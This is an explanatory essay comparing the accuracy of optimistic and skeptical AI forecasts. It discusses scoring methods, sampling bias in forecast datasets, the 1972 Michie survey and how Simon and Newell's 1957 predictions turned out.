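# Comparing the track records of optimistic and skeptical AI forecasters

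## The two records and the kinds of forecast in them

People have made forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) since the field got its name in the mid-1950s, and enough of them have come due to check. Some were too optimistic and others too skeptical. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers could not translate between human languages because translation takes intuition, which he said they cannot have. Computers now translate between most of the world's major languages. Muehlhauser (2016) discusses both men in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

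One argument drawn from these failures is that enthusiasts have repeatedly oversold AI, so short forecasts today should be discounted. Muehlhauser set out to examine this argument. The opposing argument is that machines keep doing what skeptics said they could not, so the skeptics should be discounted. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My Bet* makes a version of this argument about language models. It describes objectors who say that the tasks the current model fails need true intelligence, then move on to slightly harder tasks when a bigger model succeeds. Its example is a list of easy problems, such as counting trophies on a table, that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in January 2020 and that GPT-2 got wrong. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that newer models had fixed some of his examples but none of the general problems behind them. The two sides disagreed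 about whether the skeptic had lost because they disagreed about what he had claimed.

Someone who accepts both arguments will discount everyone's forecasts and be little closer to judging today's. Judging them requires looking at how often each side was wrong, by how much, and about what.

### Optimists, skeptics and human-level AI

In this comparison, an optimist is a forecaster who expects an AI capability early, and a skeptic is one who expects it late or never. The labels concern only timing, so a person who expects catastrophically dangerous machines within five years counts as an optimist.

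People also change sides. Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, was a firm skeptic about chess computers in January 1988. By October 1989 he was predicting that machines would beat strong grandmasters in two or three years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989). Some skeptics expect AI to arrive late rather than never, so Taube's mistake is not evidence against the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks thinks that AI research has stalled on the same problems of reasoning and common sense for fifty years. But he also thinks that general machine intelligence is of course possible in principle, and that he would not have entered the field otherwise.

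Human-level AI means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, but forecasters have set the bar in different places. The mathematician I. J. Good, writing in 1965, had in mind a machine that would far surpass the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, so his forecast could fail even if human-level AI arrived on time. By contrast, some researchers of the 1950s and 60s focused on chess. They believed that anyone who built a great chess machine would have worked out the core of human thought, so for them a chess forecast was close to a forecast about general intelligence. Machines later learned to play great chess without having general intelligence.

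### Four forms of forecast

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including claims that something is impossible. They give the example of the law of conservation of energy, which amounts to a prediction that every perpetual-motion machine will fail. By that standard, a philosopher's "machines cannot do this" and an engineer's "machines will do this by 1970" belong in the same record. They differ in when they can be tested, because only the engineer's claim has a date.

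| Form | What shows it right | What shows it wrong | When the verdict can come |
|---|---|---|---|
| "By year T" | The event happens by the end of T | T ends without the event | Right on any day up to T; wrong only when T ends |
| "Not before year T" | T arrives without the event | The event happens before T | Wrong on any day before T; right only when T arrives |
| "Centuries away" | At least two hundred years pass without the event | The event happens sooner than that | Wrong on any day; right only long after the forecaster's death |
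| "Never" | Nothing, short of a proof | The event happens once | Wrong on any day; right on no day |

The last row matters a great deal for the argument against skeptics, because a claim that machines will never do something can only be settled as wrong. Suppose ten skeptics each name a task that machines will never do, and machines go on to do three of them. If we count only settled claims, the skeptics were wrong three times out of three, and every settled claim would be wrong however good their judgment was. The other seven claims may be true, but no one can ever record them as successes, so a fair count has to divide the three errors by all ten claims.

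Optimists also make forecasts that are hard to disprove, by promising something without giving a date. At a panel discussion in 1961, Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, offered to bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long. A very wide range of dates has the same effect. In 1977 Minsky's colleague John McCarthy said the breakthroughs AI needed would take "five to 500 years", a forecast that could be wrong only if they came before 1982 or had still not come by 2477.

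Deadlines also distort the optimists' record. Forecasts with short deadlines come due first, so the settled part of the record over-represents the optimists who expected AI soonest. A forecast of "human-level AI by 1980" has failed, while one of "human-level AI by 2060", made in the same year and perhaps at the same laboratory, is still open.

### Resolution

A forecast resolves when someone can judge it right or wrong. Until then it is what statisticians call censored, because we know only that the event has not happened yet.

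Whether a forecast counts as right can depend on the exact wording of the question. At a press conference in Paris in January 1988, someone asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before the year 2000. "No way," he said. Ten months later Deep Thought, a machine from a graduate project at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen at a tournament in Long Beach, as its builders recount in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990). The question was about defeating *a* grandmaster, so that one game proved Kasparov wrong, about eleven years before the deadline.

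The size of the forecast's error depends on how the question is worded. If the question had been whether a computer would hold its own against grandmasters, the natural resolution date would be the summer of 1990, by which time Deep Thought had scored 50% in ten games against them under tournament conditions. If it had been whether a computer would beat the world champion in a match, the date would be May 1997, when Kasparov himself resigned the last game against IBM's Deep Blue after 19 moves, as Weber (1997) reported the next day in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*. "No way" is the wrong answer to all three questions, but the margin is eleven years for the original, nine and a half for the grandmaster version above, and two and a half for the world champion version.

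The optimists missed in chess too. *Deep Thought*, an item in the February 1990 issue of Compute!, reported a prediction by Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery that a computer would be world champion within four years. No computer was champion by February 1994. Deep Blue won a match in 1997 but not the title, so on a strict reading the event Adams predicted has never happened. It is reasonable to count the match as fulfilling the prediction, though late, as long as the skeptics' wording is read just as loosely.

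Armstrong and colleagues advise judging only what the forecaster wrote at the time and ignoring later explanations, because people unconsciously edit their memories until they remember having been right. Some statements also have to be left unresolved because no outcome could make them false. For example, Hsu and colleagues wrote that faster hardware "might well" make their next machine stronger than Kasparov.

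### The Brier score

Marking forecasts right or wrong treats a forecaster who said 55% like one who said 99%. The Brier score does better. Take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the result, and average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ the probability given in forecast i and oᵢ its outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

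Because the score squares the error, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. For example, if a forecaster correctly believes an event is 80% likely, saying 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while rounding up to 100% to sound decisive gives 0.20.

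Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the Brier score at the US Weather Bureau because scoring schemes there rewarded forecasters for predicting something other than what they expected. His version adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the modern score for yes-or-no events.

Most of the famous AI forecasts come with no probability. If a judge reads a flat "will" as 100%, Simon's chess forecast scores 1, the worst possible score. Kasparov's "No way", read as 0%, also scores 1. Reading forecasts this way may be unfair, since people speak more firmly than they believe, but it treats optimists and skeptics the same.

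### Baselines

A score means little by itself, because some questions are easy. A forecaster who said every January from 1956 to 2020 that there was a 5% chance of human-level AI by that December would have a Brier score of 0.0025, which looks excellent but shows no insight. Forecasters show skill only by beating a baseline, which is a simple rule that anybody could have followed, such as "no change" or "the trend continues".

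Brier's example had ten forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster removed a little over half of the baseline's error. Since nobody knows beforehand that it will rain three times in ten, Brier also tried forecasting 20% each time, based on past climate records, which scored 0.44.

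For chess, the two obvious baselines, no change and the existing trend, give different forecasts. "No computer will beat a grandmaster this year" was right every year until 1988, so a skeptic who kept repeating it only matched the no-change baseline. Hsu and colleagues say that the best programs passed a rating of 2000 in 1979 and 2200 in 1983. A straight line through those two points rises 50 points a year and reaches 2550 in 1990, when Deep Thought's rating was 2552, in the lower half of the grandmaster range. The close fit is partly luck, and one can always find a flattering line afterwards, so a judge should fix the baseline before looking at the outcomes. Still, someone who extended that line in January 1988 would have made a better forecast than the world champion did.

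### A short chronology

Optimism about AI was highest from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, to about 1973. Some of the founders, including Simon and Minsky, thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. But Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped organise the workshop, thought in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser thinks later writers exaggerate the hype of these years, and a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists partly supports him. Of those who answered, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42% expected them to take more than fifty.

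In 1966 an American advisory committee concluded that useful machine translation of scientific text was not in sight, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1973 a report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Historians disagree about how severe the funding cuts were (one describes the decade from 1975 as a boom), but the sources Muehlhauser read agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had become wary of promising human-level AI.

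The next AI boom was in expert systems, programs that capture how a specialist makes decisions in one narrow job. One of them configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser thinks this boom mostly did not bring a second wave of forecasts about human-level AI, though he calls the evidence mixed. The collection of forecasts he used contains only three published predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, all based on extrapolating computer power. He also warns that the 65 forecasts in the collection are not very diverse and may be a heavily biased sample, because most of them were easy for the searchers to find. The gap may therefore partly reflect where they looked. If he is right, however, the history of hype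 about human-level AI is one big episode involving a few often-quoted people, rather than a repeated pattern.

Since about 2012, deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, has led the field. The dispute over GPT-2 in this period was about particular tasks, whereas the failed optimistic forecasts of the 1960s were about the arrival of a complete artificial mind. Both arguments can therefore be reasonably accurate, because they are largely about different events.

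### The order of work

Comparing the records fairly takes five steps, and the order matters. The first is to collect forecasts by a rule that ignores how they turned out, because people tend to remember the spectacular failures. The second is to read each forecast in its original context to establish what the forecaster claimed would happen and by when. The third is to score the forecasts alongside a baseline, keeping the open ones in the count. The fourth is to test whether the errors share a direction, because a correction is justified if optimists were uniformly too early but not if they were wrong about some tasks and right about others. The fifth is to draw an inference about a forecast someone makes today, which is stronger the more that forecaster has in common with the people in the record.

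## Collecting forecasts without favouring the famous ones

People remember forecasts that had spectacular outcomes, such as a promise of a machine that didn't arrive by the deadline, or an expert's claim that something was impossible shortly before somebody did it. Almost nobody remembers an engineer who correctly said in 1965 that computers would still be stupid in 1980. If we build the two records from forecasts we happen to have heard of, our selection will depend on how the forecasts turned out, and this will determine much of the result before we score anything.

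### Lists selected by outcome

A list of missed AI deadlines includes only forecasts whose dates have passed without the predicted event. Mortimer Taube was wrong about machine translation, but he set no deadline, so he cannot appear on such a list, and neither can any other skeptic who said "never". Someone who reads only these lists will find many mistaken optimists and no mistaken skeptics.

Collections of refuted impossibility claims have the reverse gap, because they leave out skeptics who haven't been proved wrong. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke opened *Profiles of the Future* (1962) with eminent scientists who had declared flying machines or space travel impossible. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, use a similar story as an epigraph, about a Boeing engineer who said that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people.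 These collections include only claims that were refuted, so they omit the physicists who rule out perpetual-motion machines.

Suppose optimists in some field make 50 forecasts with deadlines, and skeptics make 50 claims that machines will never do something. Twenty of the deadlines pass, 12 of them without the predicted event, and machines do 10 of the things the skeptics ruled out. The optimists were then wrong in 12 of 20 settled cases, and the skeptics have so far been wrong in 10 of 50. Nobody could work out either figure from a list of the 12 missed deadlines and a list of the 10 refuted claims, because both lists would look the same if each side had made 5,000 forecasts and got the rest right.

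### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know an outcome, that people could have foreseen it. When someone collects old forecasts, this bias makes failed ones look foolish and makes vague warnings that happened to fit the outcome look like foresight.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct for this when they assessed the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop. Its organisers thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. The full proposal contained a research plan that broke the problem into sensible parts and recognised that exhaustive search was inefficient. The organisers included people who had built working computers and had a long record of solving hard problems by starting with simple models. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the proposal was wildly inaccurate but would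 still have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. They criticised the organisers for not saying how unsure they should have been.

Muehlhauser asked himself what he would have believed in the 1960s. He thinks he might well have shared the early optimism if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to optimists such as Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Claude Shannon and John Pierce, who doubted that progress would be quick. He admits he cannot be sure, because he reads the skeptics of the time already knowing how the next fifty years went.

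Anyone collecting forecasts today knows that human-level AI did not arrive by 1980, so they cannot select forecasts blind to the outcome. But they can set the rules for including forecasts before opening the sources, and follow those rules even when they let in dull forecasts.

### The Armstrong–Sotala dataset

The best-known attempt to collect AI forecasts systematically began at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. It paid two researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, to search the literature, and they found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012. Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

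The other 162 predictions gave no such date. Armstrong and Sotala sort predictions into four types, and they put impossibility claims under "issues and metastatements", separate from the timelines. That was sensible for a paper about dates, but it leaves a skeptic who said "never" out of the 95, even though the researchers who built the database did not set out to collect failures.

To compare the 95 forecasts, Armstrong reduced each to one year, which he called the median estimate. He took the midpoint of a range, so "between 2020 and 2040" became 2030. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's estimate. If someone forecast only partial AI, or superintelligent AI, he left the date unadjusted because there were few forecasts of either kind, in roughly equal numbers.

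These rules affect the results. Someone who says AI will come "in about 100 years" and someone who says "within about 100 years" probably mean similar things, but the midpoint rule can put them 50 years apart. AI Impacts, a research project on when human-level AI might arrive, gives this example in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Its researchers recoded the forecasts with two dates instead of one. The first is the earliest year by which the forecaster implied that human-level AI was more likely than not, and the second is the latest year at which they implied it was still less likely than not. A person who says only "there will be no AI by 2080" gets only the second date. This suits skeptics better because the collector does not have to invent an arrival date they never gave.

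AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey summaries, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, entries that were not about general AI, and some entries that the original searchers seemed to have gathered in a biased way. It then added a few missing forecasts, bringing the total to 65. The cleaning moved the mean of Armstrong's estimates from 2040 to 2046 and left the median at 2030. Recoding had a larger effect. With the two-date method, the medians were 2033 and 2037, and both means were 2067 because a few forecasters named very distant years.

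Armstrong and Sotala reported that the original 95 forecasts clustered around twenty years ahead, with 34 (36%) putting human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date of writing. The forecasts also varied widely. The standard deviation of the predicted dates was 26 years, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. The standard deviation understates the disagreement because it leaves out the seven most skeptical forecasts, which gave dates after 2100. Armstrong made one of these in 2007, forecasting AI for 2207, but says in *AI timeline prediction data* that he no longer stands by it.

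They also tested the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of those predicted AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and how many years away they predicted AI to be (r = −0.017).

Armstrong and Sotala compared the 15 forecasts that had already failed with the whole set. The time between forecast and predicted date was distributed similarly in both, so they suspected that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. AI Impacts objects in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* that the comparison suffers from a selection effect.

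Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people forecast when AI will arrive, one saying ten years, one twenty and one thirty. By the end of 2010, AI has not arrived and six of the nine forecasts have failed: all three ten-year forecasts, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. The failed forecasts average just under 17 years and the full set averages 20, although the mix of forecasts was the same each time. Failed forecasts should therefore be shorter on average than the rest. If the averages are the same, recent forecasters must be predicting shorter waits than earlier ones did.

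AI Impacts compared forecasts from before and after 2000 and found the two groups fairly similar. The exception was that all six forecasts from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The chance of that would have been one in 64 if early forecasters had been no different from later ones. Six cases are thin evidence, but they support the usual view that the first public forecasts were unusually optimistic.

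The cluster of forecasts around twenty years ahead is also weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because a reasonable person can keep giving the same answer. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, will always put the date by which it is 50% likely about twenty years ahead. The 3.4% may be wrong, but moving the date later each year is consistent with an honest forecast.

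### The misread column

Readers concluded from the 2012 paper that experts and non-experts make similar forecasts. Of the 62 "experts", 34% chose the 16–25 year range, as did 39% of the 33 "non-experts", and the two full distributions looked almost identical. If the conclusion were right, there would seem to be little reason to ask an AI researcher about timelines rather than a journalist.

The finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column dividing people into experts and non-experts. It did have a column headed "expert authority", one of eight recording how the forecaster had reached the prediction, along with others such as "causal model", "outside view" and "philosophical argument". The "expert authority" label applied to 62 forecasts and not to the other 33, which matched Armstrong and Sotala's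 counts of experts and non-experts. Sotala thought this column must have been mistaken for the one they needed, and Armstrong agreed that the finding rested on an error.

The "expert" label seems to have meant that an expert gave an opinion without supporting reasons, or that a non-expert relied on what experts said. An AI researcher who gave an argument would then have counted as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, was classed as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, a journalist, was classed as an expert. Five people, including Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Grace found only about ten obviously misplaced names among the 95 (about 30 more were dubious for other reasons), so the labels often matched actual expertise, but not closely enough to support the finding.

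Armstrong then regrouped an edited version of the data by the forecasters' occupation. The table separates people who work directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad human-like ability, from other AI researchers.

| Group | Forecast AI in 10–25 years | Forecast AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
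| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose the 10–25 year range, and people outside all these fields were the most skeptical. But the samples are small. By AI Impacts' counts, the cleaned data contains 13 forecasts from AGI researchers, 23 from other AI researchers, 14 from futurists and nine from everyone else, so the 13% in the fourth row is probably one person.

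The cluster also weakened. In the original analysis, 36% of forecasts fell within a ten-year band, but in the regrouped analysis it took a fifteen-year band to include the same share. Part of that change may come from coding the dates differently.

The correction removes one reason for ignoring AI researchers' forecasts of human-level AI, but it does not show that the researchers are good at forecasting it, since a difference between groups does not show which group is right. The correction also shows that a collection error can last for years. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the finding in 2014, and MIRI did not add a warning about the mistake to the draft until October 2017. Grace could find the mistake because the data were public.

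### Three circles of forecasters

Removing duplicates and fixing labels does not add forecasts that nobody looked for. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 cleaned forecasts by source and found that about 70% came from three narrow groups. Five were made before 1971 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 in interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

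Muehlhauser gives the number of remaining forecasts as 29, which is probably a typo for 19. The three groups add up to 46, so 29 more would make 75 in all, but 46 is 71% of 65.

Kruel interviewed a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier. But they all answered more or less the same questions within about two years, so Muehlhauser finds it tempting to treat the interviews as a survey. Kruel's choice of people and wording shaped more than a third of the dataset.

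The three groups also had ties to the searchers. MIRI, which hired the searchers, had created the website where Kruel published most of his interviews, and one of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been active on the futurists' mailing lists. These ties could have distorted the sample without any bad faith, because people look first in places they know. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from the machine-learning community might have found quite a different set of forecasts. Without searching systematically, he came across several forecasts that belonged in the collection but were missing from it.

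According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI by 2018, of varying quality. The cleaned dataset is also small, since its 65 predictions equal only about 5% of that number. They are far from a random sample, which would be large enough at that size for many purposes.

### Who publishes a date

Even a perfect search of the published record would over-represent optimists, because they are more likely to enter the field and to publish dates. People who expect thinking machines within their careers have more reason to become AI researchers than people who expect them in three centuries, who will probably work on something else. Among researchers, those who expect a breakthrough soon have more reason to publish a forecast.

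Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications in AI contain no forecast of how fast the field would progress. Most early AI scientists may have been more skeptical than Simon and Minsky without having much reason to write it down. Shannon described a chart on which his friend Ed Moore had placed many computer scientists, from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who thought the machines were already close to thinking. The chart would be useful because it included people who never published a dated forecast, but Muehlhauser did not find a surviving copy.

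In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts estimates that the optimism of people who become experts shifts the median forecast earlier by around two decades, and that the tendency to publish short forecasts shifts it earlier by less than one decade. Both estimates are judgments, but AI Impacts has some data on the effect of publication. It compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people, because a survey also reaches people who would not have volunteered a date.

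| Survey | Similar people's public statements, median | Survey answers, median | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | 11 years later |
| Kruel, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | 2 years earlier |
| AGI-09 conference | 2033 | 2040 | 7 years later |
| Bainbridge | 2062 | 2085 | 23 years later |

For the other three surveys, AI Impacts could match only a range of dates, and the survey median fell inside the range each time. It estimated the typical gap at roughly a decade. The comparison is rough, because the matched groups are small and Kruel's interviews appear on both sides of it. The gap may also be larger than it looks. Survey respondents often gave the year at which they thought AI became likely, whereas someone making a public statement may only have agreed that AI would exist by some later year. This makes the dates in the statements later, so the people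 who made them look less optimistic than they were.

Surveys have selection problems of their own. Coefficient Giving (formerly the Open Philanthropy Project) notes that many surveys of AI timelines mostly sampled either enthusiasts for human-level AI or people who were not AI scientists. A poll at an AGI conference, for example, will mostly reach people who expect AGI soon enough to think the conference worth attending.

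### The 1972 survey

The survey that does most to change the picture of early optimism is also the oldest. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported this poll of 67 computer scientists. Besides the 27% who expected human-level machines within twenty years and the 42% who expected them to take more than fifty, 32% said between twenty and fifty. (The figures add to 101 because of rounding.)

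The twenty-year forecasts made in 1972 came due in 1992, and the fifty-year forecasts in 2022. Unless human-level AI is judged to have arrived by 2022, about 59% of the respondents were wrong. The other 42%, who answered "more than fifty years", were right that it would not arrive by then. Some of them may still turn out to have been far too skeptical, because their answer covers both 2030 and 2500, but the record does not yet contain any such error.

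In the 1960s Simon, Minsky and I. J. Good made the confident forecasts that people still repeat, but the typical computer scientist who answered the 1972 poll expected a longer wait than respondents in most modern surveys. The median answer was fifty years, which AI Impacts ranked third longest among eleven surveys. Later medians were commonly between twenty and forty years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, concludes that AI researchers were not simply saying "twenty years" every year after Dartmouth.

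The poll seems to have offered only five options, with nothing between twenty years and fifty, so some of the people who chose fifty may have meant thirty-five. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were. AI Impacts notes in *Michie Survey* that Michie explained little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. We therefore do not know how the 67 respondents were chosen or how many others refused. Michie himself wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of development, and that he could only record samples of opinion.

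The 1972 poll came after sixteen years of disappointment since Dartmouth, so it does not show what the same people would have said in 1960. It is still much better evidence of opinion in 1972 than a handful of quotations. Grace counts 63 respondents, while the original dataset has only eleven other predictions from before 1980.

A reader of that dataset would hardly notice them. Armstrong took the median when a prediction came from a group of experts, so he seems to have reduced the whole poll to one prediction. The poll also appears to be in the data twice. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) reported the results again in the same year, and the dataset has a separate entry under Firschein and Coles that Grace thinks is an accidental duplicate.

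The failure rate depends heavily on whether the poll counts as one forecast or many. AI Impacts' cleaned dataset has six public statements from before 1980, each forecasting a wait of less than thirty years, and all six have failed. Counted as a single forecast of fifty years, the poll has failed too, which makes seven failures out of seven. If its 63 respondents are counted separately, about 37 of them missed, and the total is about 43 failures out of 69, or 62%. Only the first count suggests that early computer scientists were always too optimistic.

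Sixty-three answers to one poll are weaker evidence than 63 independent forecasts, because the respondents answered the same question in the same year and had probably talked to each other a good deal. It would be reasonable to report the poll and the public statements side by side instead of pooling them. Armstrong and colleagues noted that such a comparison suggests experts who volunteer forecasts may differ from the mainstream of their field, though they had only this one poll to compare.

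### A sampling procedure

These mistakes suggest a way to collect forecasts that does not depend on which ones became famous.

A collector can avoid favouring famous forecasts by choosing sources before looking at outcomes, for example by taking every article in certain journals between two dates, every speaker at a series of conferences, or everyone who meets a stated qualification. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, using a survey in October 2023. They defined their population as researchers who had published at leading AI venues, then checked whether those who replied differed from those who did not.

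The rule also works for old material. A collector who searches the 1961 panel discussion for memorable forecasts will find Minsky's bet about reading handwriting. One who decides beforehand to record every speaker will also include Shannon, who suspected that good pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, and Pierce, who said he did not know what was going to happen. Pierce made no forecast to score, but a collector should still list him, because leaving out people who decline to forecast makes the field look more confident than it was.

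Forecasts are best checked against the original text. Muehlhauser often found discrepancies between primary and secondary sources, and the searchers had assembled much of the MIRI dataset without access to the primary ones. Minsky vehemently denied making one of the most quoted early forecasts, which *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970.

Writing down the coding rules before applying them helps, as does having a second person apply them separately. Armstrong released his data both with and without his own estimates, and he asked anyone making new estimates to use the version without his and to settle their criteria in advance. Hiding the forecaster's name also helps. If that is impossible, Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett wrote the prediction, and checking whether it still seems as plausible.

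Count respondents instead of headlines. A poll of 63 people is 63 answers, and a newspaper story about it adds none.

A collection of forecasts should exclude duplicates, since the same survey may appear under two authors' names and one forecaster may repeat a date in a dozen interviews. AI Impacts kept more than one forecast from the same person only if they were at least ten years apart. This rule is sensible because it stops a talkative forecaster from dominating the record and still shows when someone changed their mind.

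Finally, a collection should keep unresolved claims, including every "never". If someone had scored the 1972 poll in January 2015 and dropped the answers that were still open, only the forecasts of twenty years or less would have counted. These made up about 17 of the 63 answers, and all of them were wrong, so the collector would have reported a 100% failure rate. By January 2023, about 26 of the other 46 had turned out right.

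## Scoring the optimists' dated forecasts

The most quoted AI forecast comes from a speech Herbert Simon gave on 14 November 1957 at the banquet of an operations research conference in Pittsburgh. The talk appeared in print as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon produced the content with Allen Newell, his collaborator at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, though writers often credit the forecasts to Simon alone.

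Scorers need the original text because people misremember even forecasts that struck them. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess expert who laughed at Simon's prediction about chess but misdates the speech to 1956. That error shifts the deadline by only a year. A missing phrase can distort a forecast more, and people often leave off the ending of one of the four forecasts Simon made that evening.

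### Simon and Newell's ten-year forecasts

Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value". Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

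Simon was extrapolating from a few machines that worked. Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, reprints the part of the talk where he lists them. One program had learned to tell a 0 from an A, another found proofs of mathematical theorems, a third played fair checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was composing music. Simon also warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

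| Forecast for 1967 | True by November 1967? | When it came true | Actual wait ÷ ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | No | May 1997, if beating the champion in a match counts | 4 |
| Important new theorem | No | 1996 on a generous reading, the 2020s on a stricter one | 3.9, or more than 6 |
| Music that critics value | Disputed | No agreed date | Unknown |
| Psychology as programs | No | Not yet | At least 6.9 |

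The chess forecast failed by a wide margin. In 1967 the best programs played like ordinary amateurs, and the Scottish master David Levy soon felt safe betting that none would beat him within ten years. No computer has ever competed for the title, so a defender could cite the condition about the rules and call the forecast void. But Deep Blue's match against Kasparov is a fair substitute here, as it was for Jim Adams's 1990 prediction.

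When the theorem forecast came true depends on what counts as "new" and "important". The program Simon described found proofs of theorems that mathematicians already knew. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, but they devised the argument and the machine checked the cases. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. A judge who thinks that problem is too minor to count would have to choose a later date.

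The music forecast is harder to score. Simon reported that a competent judge had found the ILLIAC's music aesthetically interesting, so the forecast was arguably half true when he made it. But he didn't say how many critics had to agree, or whether they should know that a computer composed the music. The forecast should stay unresolved unless the scorer settles those questions first.

Conversable Economist's version of the psychology forecast omits the ending and stops at "qualitative statements". Nearly every psychological theory consists of qualitative statements, so a judge working from that version would have to mark the forecast correct, but the full forecast failed. Newell spent decades on the problem. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (1997), after his first programs he worked increasingly on the limitations that kept them from becoming a general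 theory of the mind. His last book, published in 1990, still described progress towards that goal.

So by the deadline three of the four forecasts had failed and one was in dispute.

### The lateness ratio

"Failed" covers forecasts that were a month late and forecasts that were a century late. The lateness ratio separates them:

lateness ratio = (year of the event − year of the forecast) ÷ (years the forecaster allowed)

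A ratio of 1 means the event happened when forecast, and a ratio above 1 means it happened later. Simon and Newell allowed ten years for chess, but it took forty, so their ratio is 4.

Later optimists did better on the same event. The February 1990 magazine prediction that a computer would be champion within four years has a ratio of about 1.8. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) that a computer would defeat the world champion by 1998. He allowed eight years from publication and the event took seven, for a ratio of 0.9. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, correctly counts this prediction among his successes.

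Treating "within ten years" as a forecast of ten years is generous, because ten years is the outer limit. If Simon thought seven years most likely, his ratio for chess would be 5.7.

When the event hasn't happened, the time elapsed so far gives only a minimum ratio. For the psychology forecast, that minimum is 6.9 and rises by 0.1 every year. For a forecast that missed its deadline last month, it is barely above 1. Recent failures therefore look milder than old ones, so small ratios don't show that today's optimists are better calibrated.

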